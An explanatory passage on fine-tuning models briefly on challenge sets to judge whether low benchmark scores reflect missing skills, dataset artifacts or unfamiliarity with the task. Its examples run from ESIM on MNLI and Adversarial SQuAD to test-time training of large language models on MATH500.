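Liu and colleagues tried the method on ESIM and the simpler decomposable attention model, both trained on MNLI. The challenge sets came from other researchers, who had altered MNLI sentence pairs or written new ones. The second sentence of every pair ended with "and true is true" in the word-overlap set and "and false is not true" in the negation set. Fine-tuning ESIM on just 100 examples from either set, equivalent to less than 0.03 percent of the MNLI training data, closed over 90 percent of its gap on that set, and its MNLI score stayed high.

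Fine-tuning closed little of the gap for misspelled words, even in a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter. It didn't help with very long first sentences either, though ESIM's gap there was only 2.5 points before fine-tuning. These failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because more examples or different training settings might have worked.

### When a closed gap is misleading

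The challenge set on numerical reasoning shows why a closed gap can mislead. Its pairs require comparing quantities, such as 350 pounds of cement with "less than 750 pounds". ESIM closed the gap after 100 examples and the simpler model after 750, but both then did substantially worse on MNLI. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn to reason about numbers from so few examples, and found that three simple rules could get over 80 percent of the set right. For instance, 35 percent of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those were labeled "neutral". The models probably learned rules like these.

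The successes on the word-overlap and negation sets may be partly due to the same problem. Every altered sentence ends with the same phrase, so a model can learn to ignore that phrase and still be misled by other overlapping words. A test with different wording would show whether the model had learned more than to ignore the phrase.

A model can also use a sentence's position as a shortcut. In Adversarial SQuAD, each altered passage ends with a distracting sentence that resembles the question. Fine-tuning the question-answering model BiDAF on 400 examples closed over 60 percent of the gap but lowered its score on SQuAD. Liu and colleagues suspect that it learned to ignore the end of the passage. To check for this, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, built a version with the sentences in random order. Before fine-tuning, their own model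 correctly answered 45 percent of the questions with a distracting sentence and 75 percent of those without one. They report that fine-tuning it on the most ambiguous examples, where its accuracy varied most during training, greatly improved its score on Adversarial SQuAD with little loss on other tests.

An uneven mix of labels can also distort the result. Liu and colleagues warn that if nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, the model may just learn to give that answer. A similar problem probably affected an experiment by Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, which tested whether RoBERTa could judge statements about tables. They fine-tuned the model on 100 statements they had edited, often to reverse the correct label. Accuracy on edited statements with reversed labels rose from 51.5 to 57.9 percent, but accuracy on the standard test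 fell from 74.9 to 67.4 percent. They conclude that the model relies too heavily on accidental patterns in its training data.

However, the standard test has three labels, and none of the edited statements was "neutral". Accuracy on the original non-neutral statements fell by only 0.9 points, so most of the 7.4-point loss probably came from neutral statements, because fine-tuning had taught the model to answer "neutral" less often. The experiment with altered tables is better evidence of a real conflict, since accuracy fell by 5.9 points even without the neutral statements.

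### Brief training for large language models

Inoculation is harder to interpret for large language models, because outsiders usually can't check what the original training data lacked. But brief training can still show whether a low score is easy to correct. A related method, train-before-test, fine-tunes every model on a task before comparing scores. These scores can depend heavily on the fine-tuning data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, differed by over 16 points depending on the collection.

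Wang and Heckel therefore trained models on the benchmark itself, giving them the correct answer to only one problem. After training on that problem, a model attempts each remaining problem several times and gets a reward for matching its own most common answer. They compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other developers had trained further to reason. These versions initially scored an average of 27 points higher, but the gap almost disappeared after every model had trained on the benchmark. In a separate check, models did nearly as well on problems left out of the benchmark training as on those included, so they had not just memorized answers.

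Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. This is plausible but not certain, because the practice may also have taught the original model to reason better. The 27-point gap came from scores in earlier papers, so differences in prompts and scoring may also have contributed. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead after practice.

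They also tested models on diagnosing patients from medical records. Scores were low at first, but after practice the models were about as accurate as human doctors. A team that saw only the first scores might have concluded that the models lacked medical skill. The result shows that much of the loss could be recovered quickly. It doesn't rule out a distribution shift, because an unfamiliar task format is also a difference between the training data and the test.

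A team that can't retrain a model can put a few worked examples in the prompt instead, but examples don't help every model. *Text2World* (2025) tested whether models could turn written descriptions into formal planning rules. Examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on part of the task by over 20 percent but lowered GPT-4o-mini's. If examples don't help, that is poor evidence that the model can't learn the task, since it may just be bad at using examples. In the same study, fine-tuning on 601 artificial sets of rules helped Llama 3.1 70B more than Llama 3.1 8B.

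A team that briefly trains the film classifier on restaurant reviews should train a second copy on the same number of additional film reviews. If that copy improves just as much on restaurant reviews, the classifier needed more training, not restaurant examples specifically. The team should also keep a second test set of restaurant reviews from another site. If the classifier improves only on reviews from the site that supplied the training examples, it has probably learned patterns specific to that site.
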